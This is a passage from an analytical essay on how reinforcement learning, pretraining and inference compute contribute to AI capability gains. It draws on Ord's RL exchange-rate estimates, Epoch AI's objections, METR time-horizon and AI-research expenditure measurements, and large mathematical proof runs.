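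It did so by merging several rules into one step. If "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", for example, the model learned to turn "bae" directly into "a". These shortcuts began to spread only after about 5,000 training steps, so shorter experiments could miss such gains. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had to simplify logic circuits. In both cases, however, RL built the new procedure from steps the model could already perform.

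Researchers disagree about how much of this groundwork RL needs. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that a model that knew two operations on text could learn through RL to apply one after the other, and then to chain more than two. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, RL lengthened such chains only if earlier training had included short ones. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model knew each skill separately.

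Outside help can also expand the range of problems a model can solve. The training method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) finds problems at the limit of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies RL. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256. The method may be less useful to the leading laboratories, whose best models have no stronger model to learn from.

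Cheng and colleagues got mixed results from the same RL-trained models. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, RL on math problems raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1024 often fell. The results also depended on the training problems, since adding coding problems reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

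They also compared the strategies in the models' written solutions. After RL, Qwen used fewer different strategies per question (2.7 on average, down from 3.2), but 13% of its solutions used a strategy that the base model hadn't used in 16 attempts. The base model might well have used some of these in a larger sample. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can raise or lower pass@1024 just by changing how often a model uses strategies it already has, so a higher pass@k doesn't prove that the model has gained a new ability.

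RL seems able to combine known skills into new ones, but there is little sign that it can supply skills whose components the model lacks. Even if RL only draws out abilities the base model already has, the limit set by the base model may still be some way off. Yue and colleagues tested six RL algorithms, and each left the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Closing that gap could sustain progress for a while after pretraining slowed, which would delay the slowdown without making it milder.

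### What stalled pretraining would do to RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured the dependence on pretraining directly. They used chess, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught a selection of them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, the results fitted this law:

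R = f(L_pt) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L_pt is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute spent on RL. The first term gives the score at a fixed reference amount of RL, C_ref, which was higher for models with a lower pretraining loss. The correlation between the models' rankings by pretraining loss and by score reached 0.99 in absolute value at the largest amount of RL. The second term gives the gain from further RL. Its slope, g, rose with the amount of pretraining data, so models pretrained on more data also improved faster.

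The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and applied RL at different points between 10 and 200 billion pretraining tokens.

If pretraining stopped improving, f and g would stay constant. Each tenfold increase in RL compute would still add the same number of points until the curve flattened, but RL would no longer become more productive from one generation of models to the next. The ceiling might also stop rising, because it depended on pretraining loss in models with 20 million parameters, the only size that Shen and colleagues trained long enough to estimate a ceiling.

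As compute budgets grew, the best share for RL in the 20-million-parameter models rose from 5% to 32%. This supports laboratories' shift towards RL, but the best results still came from increasing pretraining as well. Shen and colleagues also saw both of the effects that researchers argue about: on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened moves that the model already preferred, while on hard ones it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. It also reinforced wrong moves on the hard puzzles. Pass@16 hardly changed in the larger models.

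The shortage of training text affects RL less than pretraining. Tan and colleagues found that reusing each math problem up to 25 times did not noticeably worsen results when the total amount of training stayed the same. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit, learning those particular problems at the expense of others.

### Transfer beyond the trained domain

For RL to lead to AGI, training in one subject would have to help in others, or developers would have to train models in a great many subjects. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, training on mathematics improved results on both easier and harder math tests but did almost nothing for coding and science questions, and the larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

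Cheng and colleagues found that the outcome also depends on the base model. They gave Qwen and Google's Gemma the same math training, and on many other tasks one improved while the other declined. Their explanation is that RL makes a model favour strategies that work on the training problems, which helps with another task only if the same strategies work there. Yuan and colleagues found that a model transferred the skill of chaining operations to a different task, but the model already knew that task's basic operations.

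Developers can train a model on several subjects at once. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and coding together, it improved predictably at both. But if training on one subject does little to improve performance in others, each new subject needs its own problems and share of compute, and rapid improvement in mathematics overstates progress towards AGI.

### Frontier runs and hard-to-check tasks

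Wen and colleagues point out that most open studies use models with at most 32 billion parameters because RL takes so much compute. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many, on older chips, for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

Larger models, larger batches and longer reasoning all raised the performance ceiling in the open experiments, so the leading laboratories may have more room to improve than these curves suggest, though they may already have used much of it. Outsiders have to infer the returns from what the laboratories publish, as Toby Ord did with OpenAI's charts.

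The open experiments offer even less guidance on tasks without an answer key. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes RL with verifiable rewards as confined to areas such as mathematics and competitive programming. Long tasks also increase the model time needed for each comparison. If one attempt takes a model ten hours, a group of 16 attempts takes 160 hours of model time, and all 16 may fail. Khatri and colleagues leave RL on tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work, so their curves do not show how quickly RL would improve a model at such tasks or where the improvement would level off.

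## What released reasoning models show about returns to reinforcement learning

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) estimates the returns to RL from OpenAI's charts for three generations of reasoning models: o1 (2024), o3 (2025) and GPT-5 (2025). Ord concluded that RL compute has to grow about 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference. In his view, developers had been able to make such large increases only because they started with so little RL. Models released since then give some indication of how well his conclusion has held up.

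### From two slopes to 10,000x

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's scores on AIME, a difficult American math competition for school students. One graph plotted the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Both used a logarithmic scale that covered about a hundredfold increase, and on both the points lay close to a straight line. Ord compared the slopes:

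1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
2. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to about 66%, which Ord describes as almost exactly half the slope.
3. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes four orders of magnitude instead of two, so RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold.

Small differences in reading the graph change the result a lot. If 33 points per hundredfold increase is exactly right, the answer is about 4,000x. A later OpenAI chart gives a figure between the two. It covers a thousandfold increase in RL compute for o1 and another tenfold for o3, over which the score rises from about 26% to 88%.

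Under Ord's rule, a tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as tripling inference compute. That fits o3, which had about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of software engineering and science. Ord takes this as consistent with another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not said how much GPT-5 received, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. Some of the gains in both comparisons may also have come from improvements in OpenAI's methods rather than from more RL compute.

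Ord suggests that RL scales poorly because it gives the model little information. In pretraining, a model can learn from every token it predicts, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens to receive a single reward. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining.

The handicap can explain the shallow slope only if it grows during training, because a constant handicap would shift the line on a logarithmic graph to the right without flattening it. The handicap grows when attempts become longer. In DeepSeek's R1 training, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. When each step needs more compute than the last in this way, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope is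 half what it would be with attempts of constant length.

### From 10,000x to 1,000,000x

Ord also estimated how much RL it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier studies, one of them on board games, had estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about a 1,000-fold increase in inference, or three orders of magnitude. RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude, so it would have to grow 1,000,000-fold.

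He calls this an educated guess. It multiplies two uncertain exchange rates, and because both are exponents, modest errors in either change the result greatly. If RL needed only 1.5 orders of magnitude for each order of magnitude of inference, the estimate would be about 30,000x.

### Objections to the estimate

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI argued that the 10,000x figure rests on very little data. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the graphs had few points, and slopes often depend on training details that outsiders don't know. Ord had found a later version of the o1 graphs with the relative amounts of compute marked, so the hundredfold range is fairly secure, but the small number of points and the unknown training details remain problems.

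Epoch AI's more important objection is that better methods can make the slope steeper. It cites a paper on RL scaling in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, although the experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. If OpenAI's slope doubled, scaling RL would be as effective as scaling inference in Ord's comparison, and going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000 times.

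OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a tiny part of the training cost. Epoch AI thinks algorithms have probably improved since then, largely through better and more varied training tasks. Developers have also put much of their effort into applying RL to new subjects, which would not show up in a math score. A lasting increase in the slope would soften the drop in the yearly probability of AGI, but Epoch AI has no newer curve from a leading laboratory showing that the slope has increased.

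Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with enough inference, adding inference is often more efficient than adding RL. But RL also lets models do tasks that earlier ones could not do with any amount of inference, and Ord's exchange rate doesn't measure that gain. Both think much of RL's benefit comes from letting models use longer outputs well. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6. With equally long reasoning, the new model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from being able to use about 30 times as many tokens.

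### A newer comparison with pretraining

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, includes figures that allow a more direct comparison. Kaplan wanted to show that pretraining loss does not reflect gains from RL. The Japanese news site oaoage lists his figures for four OpenAI models in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The models are scored on AECI, an index that Anthropic calculates from many capability tests.

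| | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The nearly identical losses of the first three models are consistent with a report by SemiAnalysis that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis concludes that RL and other post-training accounted for 18 months of improvement. RL therefore raised capability a great deal without better pretraining. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which had a better base model.

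The figures also allow a rough estimate of the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5 had about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, according to another essay by Ord, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative). If GPT-4o used about as much as GPT-4, ten times more pretraining compute added 10 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, while ten times more RL compute added 6.5 from o1 to o3. At those rates, matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take about 1,200 times more RL compute, far less than Ord's figure of a million.

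This estimate depends on only two pairs of models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the evaluations behind the scores used different settings. Reasoning models also use more inference on each task. Ord counts the effect of that separately, but this comparison attributes it to RL.

Even on this more favourable estimate, each tenfold increase in RL adds less than a tenfold increase in pretraining did. If training compute grew 1.5x a year, a 1,200-fold increase would take more than 17 years, while a hundredfold increase would take 11. RL would have to become considerably more efficient than it was in 2024 and 2025 to make up for slower compute growth.

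### Why the first increases were cheap

If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and RL uses r units, a tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies the total by (1 + 10r) / (1 + r).

| RL compute compared with pretraining | Total cost before | Total cost after 10x more RL | Increase in total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09x |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8x |
| Equal | 2 | 11 | 5.5x |
| Ten times as much | 11 | 101 | 9.2x |

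Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. With about 9% more training compute, a developer gets the same improvement as from tripling the number of tokens used on every task, which is well worth it for a company with many customers. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same improvement requires 5.5 times the total training compute.

Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL compute had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost about a millionfold. For xAI's Grok 4, which trained on 200,000 chips, that would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

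RL stops being cheap to scale up somewhat earlier than a count of calculations suggests, because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. In its estimates of training costs, Epoch AI assumes that RL achieves 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed and pretraining 15–35%. At the midpoints of these ranges, a calculation in RL takes twice as much chip time as one in pretraining, so RL would take up half the chip time when it made up only a third of the calculations.

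### The end of the catch-up

Josh You of Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that the fast growth in the computation used for RL would soon end. It had increased tenfold from o1 to o3 in only four months. According to the same analysis, DeepSeek's R1 had used about 6 × 10²³ calculations for RL, around 20% of the amount used for its pretraining, while Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra had used less than 1%. The largest training runs of any kind exceeded 10²⁶ calculations.

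RL compute could therefore grow about 170-fold from R1's level before it matched the largest training runs. If it grew tenfold every four months, that would take about nine months. After that, Josh You expected RL compute to grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about 4x a year. He added that progress in reasoning models might slow down too, unless most of it came from better data and algorithms.

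On Ord's reading of the charts, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds about 15 points on a test like AIME. At that rate, increasing RL compute tenfold every four months would add 45 points a year, if the test were hard enough to leave room for the gain. Increasing it 4x a year would add about 9 points, and 1.5x a year would add fewer than 3.

The prediction about compute seems to have come true. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought in November that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that level. In October 2026 Todd said for 80,000 Hours that RL was now the majority of training compute, though he gave no source for that share.

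Newer disclosures point the same way, but they don't come from the largest laboratories. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares the cost of full-scale post-training with that of pretraining in early 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most researchers.

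Anthropic's case is less clear. The company said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this count includes RL. These models therefore used no more training compute than the largest runs of early 2025. Nesov replied that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

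Anthropic may therefore still be able to get a one-off gain by moving chips from other work to RL. Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid algorithmic progress, so growth in compute may have contributed less to recent improvement than You and Ord assumed.

### Did progress speed up?

If RL compute grew so much, the catch-up should be visible in the trend of AI capabilities. The most widely used measure is the time horizon published by the research organisation METR. It measures how long a task can be, in the time human experts need to do it, for a model to complete it at a given success rate. Todd reports that the 50% time horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since.

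Ryan Greenblatt's figures in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) show a more gradual change, with a doubling time of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had seen reasonable arguments that large increases in RL might bring eight-hour tasks within reach by August 2025, but progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, with no very large jump. That is a modest return on such a rapid expansion of RL, and it fits Ord's view that RL scales poorly.

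Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to test whether the acceleration was real: METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), a math index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning coding test. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure, from a straight line to a curve that shoots up to infinity. It then checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, added another data point and repeated the test.

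On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted progress nearly as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but doesn't give a precise rate.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their RL on such conditions. The benchmark also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where RL works best. If the speed-up came from RL, progress on work that computers can't easily check may have accelerated much less.

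The timing only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, five months before OpenAI announced o1. The time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Developers were also making models think longer during these months, so the trend doesn't distinguish the effect of RL from that of inference. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the possibility that both measures accelerated because of a shared flaw in how benchmarks measure ability, in which case neither would corroborate the other.

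### A faster trend or a head start

Some forecasters argued in 2025 that the acceleration was only RL catching up with pretraining. After that, they argued, time horizons would grow at their old rate again and stay less than a year ahead of the earlier trend.

If progress runs at s times its old speed for m months, it ends up m × (s − 1) months ahead of the old trend. If the faster growth began in October 2024 and lasted 23 months, until September 2026, Epoch AI's 40% speed-up would give a head start of about 9 months. Todd's change from seven-month to four-month doublings, a 75% speed-up, would give about 17 months. "Less than a year" was a reasonable estimate in 2025, but it now holds only for Epoch AI's speed-up.

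Even 17 months would be only a delay, and Epoch AI's test can't rule out that growth will return to its old rate.

### Models released in 2026

Progress on the main benchmarks did not slow during 2026, as it should have if the catch-up had driven the acceleration and ended around the start of the year. By September, the best models could complete tasks of more than 16 hours at 50% success, beyond the range that METR's tasks were designed to measure, and three-hour tasks at 80%. In August 2025, Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had practically solved it by September 2026.

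The progress of 2026 doesn't show that the returns to RL improved, because developers also changed other things. Todd reports that Anthropic's Mythos was well ahead of the trend on a combination of benchmarks, and that the leading explanation is a much larger pretraining run. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has fixed its problems with pretraining. The period when OpenAI kept reusing GPT-4o therefore remains the best evidence on RL alone, and the progress of 2026 is weaker evidence of what would happen if pretraining stopped growing.

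AI may also have sped up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's help with the research probably caused most of this speedup.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, which let Anthropic take the lead. On this account, the pace of progress at the frontier did not double twice. AI agents were not yet good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up, so Anthropic's might be the same gain from large-scale RL, a year later.

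One difficulty is that Anthropic was already benefiting from RL before its trend changed. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. Claude 3.7 came out in early 2025, well before the change. Later that year, Anthropic may still have expanded RL much further.

If nostalgebraist is right, the laboratories have been catching up one after another, so the industry's fast progress would last longer than any single laboratory's. But nostalgebraist also finds that OpenAI's progress has stayed roughly constant since it sped up in 2024. If OpenAI was catching up only temporarily, its progress should eventually slow, unless larger pretraining runs or better algorithms have made up the difference.

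Benchmarks may also overstate how much of this progress carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's benchmark predicted.

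## Measurements of what more inference per task buys

The scores of released models reflect both better training and longer thinking, so researchers can measure the effect of inference more directly by comparing the same model's results at different budgets. In mathematics, where a computer can check each proof, a very large budget has helped to solve a famous problem. In a test on AI research, agents ran out of useful ideas after spending a few thousand dollars. Prices also fall so quickly that a fixed increase in spending mostly buys a capability earlier, unless developers can use the results to train the next model.

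### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams

The simplest way to use more inference is to let a model write more tokens before it answers. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) collected benchmark results from many models to see whether developers could use inference to get around a proposed international cap on training compute. In every period, extra tokens added less and less, and scores flattened beyond some number of tokens. This plateau is a harder limit than a logarithmic law, under which returns diminish but scores keep rising. On AIME and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the plateau has shifted to higher token counts over time, so newer models can make use of longer reasoning. On two other tests it shifted to slightly lower counts.

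These data combine different models, so some of the flattening may come from weaker models that happen to write a lot. Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, had nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b and scored higher at every token count. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Ruiloba Portilla attributes this to larger models making better use of extra thinking on hard tasks. If so, for the work that matters most for AGI, inference is a poor substitute for training.

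A developer can also run a model many times and select one of the answers, but this only helps if the selection method picks the right one. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the correct answer 97% of the time, so a program that can recognise it will find it that often. If the developer has to take the most common answer instead, extra attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be selected.

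In 2024 experiments by Bradley Brown and colleagues, the share of problems that a model solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude, according to a review of ways to measure AI agents by METR (2026). Without an automatic check, majority voting and reward models (networks that score answers) stopped helping after several hundred attempts. Returns can be slow even with a check. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode solved over 15% of its problems with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million, so doubling the score took about a thousand times as many tries.

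METR adds that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. This matters for long projects. A 100-step job succeeds 37% of the time if each step has a 99% chance of success, and 90% of the time if each step has a 99.9% chance. Using inference to check each step could therefore help more than benchmark scores suggest, if the model can recognise its own mistakes.

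Developers can also split a task among many agents. A team of agents finishes sooner and can handle more material than fits in one model's context window, but it needs a way to tell good contributions from bad ones. This is easy in formal mathematics, where a program called Lean can check proofs. One Google DeepMind system runs several agents independently and tests their drafts with Lean after every turn. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. On a project without such a checker, the agents or a human have to judge the contributions, and one agent's error can spoil the work of others.

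### Agents' returns to spending on AI research

The benefits of inference would last if developers could use it to develop better training algorithms. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. The contest resembles real AI research more than most benchmarks do. To set an earlier record, contestants invented Muon, a training algorithm that is now widely used.

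METR wanted to find each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR interviewed two leading contestants and estimated that a human needs about 16 hours to make training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then ran six long attempts with AI agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR repeated the measurements, the gains were noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At the human rate, $3,000 buys a speed-up of about 1.2%.

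In most attempts, 70–90% of the cost came from the experiments the agents ran rather than from their tokens. METR thinks a more efficient set-up would make the same improvements cheaper but probably wouldn't lead to larger ones. The cost figures for humans are rough, and the test didn't cover humans and agents working together. It also left out Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. A model that is so much better at exploring might keep finding improvements for longer.

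METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent picks the apples on the lower branches quickly and cheaply, but it can't reach any higher. Few apples are left for a second run, so doubling the budget doesn't double the harvest. Humans pick more slowly but can reach the higher branches.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, sees the same pattern across many kinds of work. Agents generally either do a task more cheaply than a human or can't do it at all. If so, spending 100 times more on each task would add little, and most new capability would have to come from better models. METR's review quotes a similar finding by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues (2026), that newer models improve mainly by doing more tasks, and doing them more reliably, rather than by being more efficient.

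### The exchange rate between training and inference

Before reasoning models existed, researchers had estimated how much inference could replace a given amount of training. In 2021 Andy Jones trained programs similar to AlphaZero to play the board game Hex on boards of up to 9 × 9 cells, and varied how many positions they searched before each move. With ten times more training, a program needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. Search works unusually well in Hex because the game has exact rules and a clear winner.

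Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI examined a wider range of methods in 2023, including search and repeated attempts. Ruiloba Portilla summarises their result as showing that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute could reduce training compute by about a factor of ten. Beyond some point, more inference no longer made up for less training, nor more training for less inference.

Ruiloba Portilla's newer comparison gives a similar rate. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300 to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as a difference of 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude), but the two token counts differ by only about 14 times (1.2 orders of magnitude). A smaller model also needs less compute per token, so the difference in compute could be smaller still.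 But the comparison uses the best models in each group, which differ in age and design as well as in training compute.

If training compute grew 1.5x a year after the slowdown instead of 4x, it would fall behind the old trend by a factor of 2.7 each year. At the exchange rate of 1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference for each order of magnitude of training, developers would have to increase inference per task roughly three- to fourfold every year to make up the difference.

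If the supply of chips also grew only 1.5x a year, they could do this only by cutting the number of tasks by more than half each year. Software that produces tokens with less compute would help, but the present trend already includes some of that improvement. So inference could replace the lost growth in training for a while on a shrinking set of valuable tasks, but probably not across the whole economy.

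### How much recent progress came from longer thinking

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* gives the figures behind the comparison of Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 3.7 mentioned earlier. Ord assumed that Anthropic built Sonnet 3.7 from Sonnet 3.6. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths of reasoning, then measured how far Sonnet 3.6 fell below that line at the same number of tokens. That gap is the gain from RL at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from longer reasoning.

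| | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning. It compared Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking switched off, and counted the whole difference as the effect of training. But even without extended thinking, Sonnet 3.7 produced two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6, so some of the difference came from longer answers, which Ord's method corrects for.

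The shares can still be misleading because the two gains depend on each other. RL trained the model to make good use of longer reasoning, so Anthropic couldn't have achieved the same improvement by letting Sonnet 3.6 write more. Ord also compared only one pair of models, from the beginning of the reasoning era.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match early reasoning models in mathematics and science, with a plausible range of 1x to 100x. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined. Models improved little at creative writing, for example, or at guessing where a photo was taken.

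In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt separates inference scaling from the extra tokens that larger tasks naturally need, just as they need more hours from a human. Suppose one model does a job for $3 that a human would do for $100, and its successor does a $1,000 job for $30. The bill has grown tenfold, but AI still costs 3% as much as a human. Greenblatt would call it inference scaling only if that percentage rose. He draws this distinction because the percentage can't rise far before AI loses its cost advantage. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks at a similar percentage of the human cost, though he illustrated this with invented data.

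Ord proposed much the same test of whether costs grow faster than time horizons. METR's task data favour Greenblatt's view. At public token prices, recent models completed tasks near their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and this percentage did not rise from one frontier model to the next. Even with spending limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon doubled about every three months.

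Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, but his method overstates the cost of an hour's work. He divided the budget at which a model's time horizon levels off by the length of that horizon, and that budget also covers successes on much longer tasks. The 3% figure has a weakness too, because it covers only tasks that the models completed, which may be the cheaper ones.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. This is compatible with Greenblatt's view if those models were also doing larger tasks.

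If AI costs 3% as much as a human, customers could spend about 33 times as much on each task before losing the cost advantage. They can use up this margin only once, and it would last about three years if inference per task grew by a factor of three to four each year to make up for slower training.

More inference might also help less than it seems to. Greenblatt guesses that in areas where answers are easy to check, the time horizon might double with every eightfold increase in inference, once a model is past the range in which it works efficiently. A 33-fold increase would then lengthen the horizon about 3.2 times. If the horizon normally doubles every four months, that equals seven months of progress. If the slowdown stretched each doubling to a year, the same gain would equal 20 months.

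### Very large runs in mathematics

The clearest successes of heavy inference use come from mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents took about 88 hours, and that writing and checking the proof in Lean took another 17.

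This was the run of over 100 billion tokens mentioned at the beginning. If the agents shared the work equally, each wrote at least 10 million tokens, or about 30 a second for the whole 88 hours. The run was therefore large both because it used many agents and because each one reasoned at length.

Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that finding the proof cost $2.7 million and took 6.5 × 10²³ calculations, about as much compute as DeepSeek used for all of R1's reinforcement learning. For nine other problems that AI has solved, Binder estimates an average cost of $110 each. These estimates are very uncertain because the laboratories publish little about compute, but they differ by a factor of about 24,000.

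Mathematicians would have needed far more than $110 for most of these problems. Binder takes the effort behind one research paper, about 0.37 years of full-time work, as a rough lower bound for a solution. At a salary of $100,000 a year, that work would cost $37,000. The nine cheap solutions fit Cunningham's observation that agents usually do a task cheaply or not at all. The Navier–Stokes proof is an exception, because agents kept making progress far beyond the usual budget.

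Binder's figures cover only successes, so they don't show how often a run of that size fails. OpenAI tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems. It had started after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related problems with publicly available models for almost a year and had made a breakthrough in August. Heavy inference may have replaced much of the human guidance and time that their approach needed.

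A curve showing how the chance of success changes with inference compute would be better evidence than a single success. METR notes that OpenAI published one for the unit-distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had found a counterexample. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. The curve covers only this problem, which OpenAI chose to present.

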